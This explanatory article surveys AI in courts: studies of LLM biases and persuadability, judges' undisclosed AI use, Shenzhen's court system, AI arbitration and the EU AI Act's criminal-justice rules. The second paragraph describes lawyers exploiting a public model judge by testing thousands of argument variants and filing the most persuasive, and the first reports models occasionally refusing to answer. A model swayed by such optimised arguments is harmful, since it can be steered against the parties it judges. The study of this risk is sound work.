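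*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five language models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for two biases. The models were less swayed by a person's prestige than people are, but they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The results varied between models and from run to run, and the models occasionally refused to answer. The paper concludes that these problems limit the models' immediate use in helping judges.

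Lawyers might also learn to exploit a model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this risk by giving a model the facts of a case and arguments written by another model, then asking it how a US, English or Irish court should decide. If the judge were a publicly available model, a rich client's lawyers could test thousands of versions of an argument on it and file the one that won most often, which they can't do with a human judge.

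Some legal questions have no answer that researchers can mark as correct. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) studies how chatbots judge whether behaviour was "reasonable", a standard used in much of the law. The paper notes the concern that people's judgments of reasonableness may vary between demographic groups. Jurors bring some of those differences to their deliberations and have to argue about them, whereas a chatbot that matched the average person would hide them.

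### Judges who use AI

Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School. In an early public example, Judge Kevin Newsom consulted a language model in a 2024 insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He explained how in a separate opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"* reproduces in part. The model's answer didn't determine the outcome. Because Newsom disclosed his use of the model, the parties and other judges could examine it.

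Judges don't always have to disclose their use of AI. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that people won't know whether it is reviewing their case. Official guidance in England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name, but doesn't generally require them to describe their preparatory work. Interim guidance issued in 2025 for the US federal courts warns against delegating decisions to AI.

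Holding judges responsible is a weak protection if nobody can tell when they have broken the rules. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed errors in them, and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft the rulings. A draft without obvious mistakes might have gone unchallenged, even if the judge had barely read it.

Suing a judge for relying on AI is unlikely to succeed. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity covers a judge accused of relying entirely on AI in an order. This immunity protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts. The person affected can still appeal, but would need to find a fault in the order itself.

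In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) considers judges' current choices of AI tools unsatisfactory and proposes a secure system, run by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. Courts could then measure a tool's errors before it affects anyone's case. If they published the results, defendants would also have some evidence of the tool's reliability.

China's courts use AI on a much larger scale. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that a system introduced in Shenzhen in June 2024 has assisted with more than 600,000 cases. Officially, the system only assists, because only judges can bear responsibility for rulings. The number of cases doesn't show how often judges change the system's output, which would better indicate who is deciding.

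### Rulings without a judge

Estonia's robot judge for small claims, the best-known example of its kind, does not exist. News outlets reported in 2019 that the country was building one, but its justice ministry later denied this.

Machines are more likely to make rulings in private arbitration than in court, because the parties can agree by contract to accept those rulings. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator, first introduced for construction disputes argued only in writing. The AI analyses the case and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews and issues it, so the draft is closer to a recommendation than a ruling.

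In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus as a machine that automates all dispute resolution. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and reduces the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Because they are selling it, their claim about its performance needs independent tests.

Cheaper, automated arbitration could help people who can't afford to arbitrate. But a company might put it in the small print of a contract that customers have little choice but to sign. US courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, and a mistake about the law is usually not enough. A customer who lost because the machine made such a mistake might have no way to appeal.

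### The EU AI Act in criminal justice

The AI Act treats some of these tools as high-risk and bans others. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

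The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the reliability of evidence. It also includes tools they use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, if those tools don't rely solely on profiling. The Act counts the bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities, so a prison service's use of a tool like COMPAS would probably be high-risk. A tool that relied only on a personality questionnaire could be banned instead.

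The list also includes systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, as well as similar tools for arbitration and other out-of-court settlement. It doesn't include programs that only remove names from judgments or handle other administrative tasks. The Act's introduction says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Like the GDPR's recitals, this isn't binding by itself.

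Most duties for these high-risk systems start in December 2027. Developers will have to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly, and design it so that people can oversee it. The users in these rules are courts and prison services, not defendants. Article 86 may entitle a defendant to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but nothing in the Act requires the state to show why it didn't use a model the defendant could understand.
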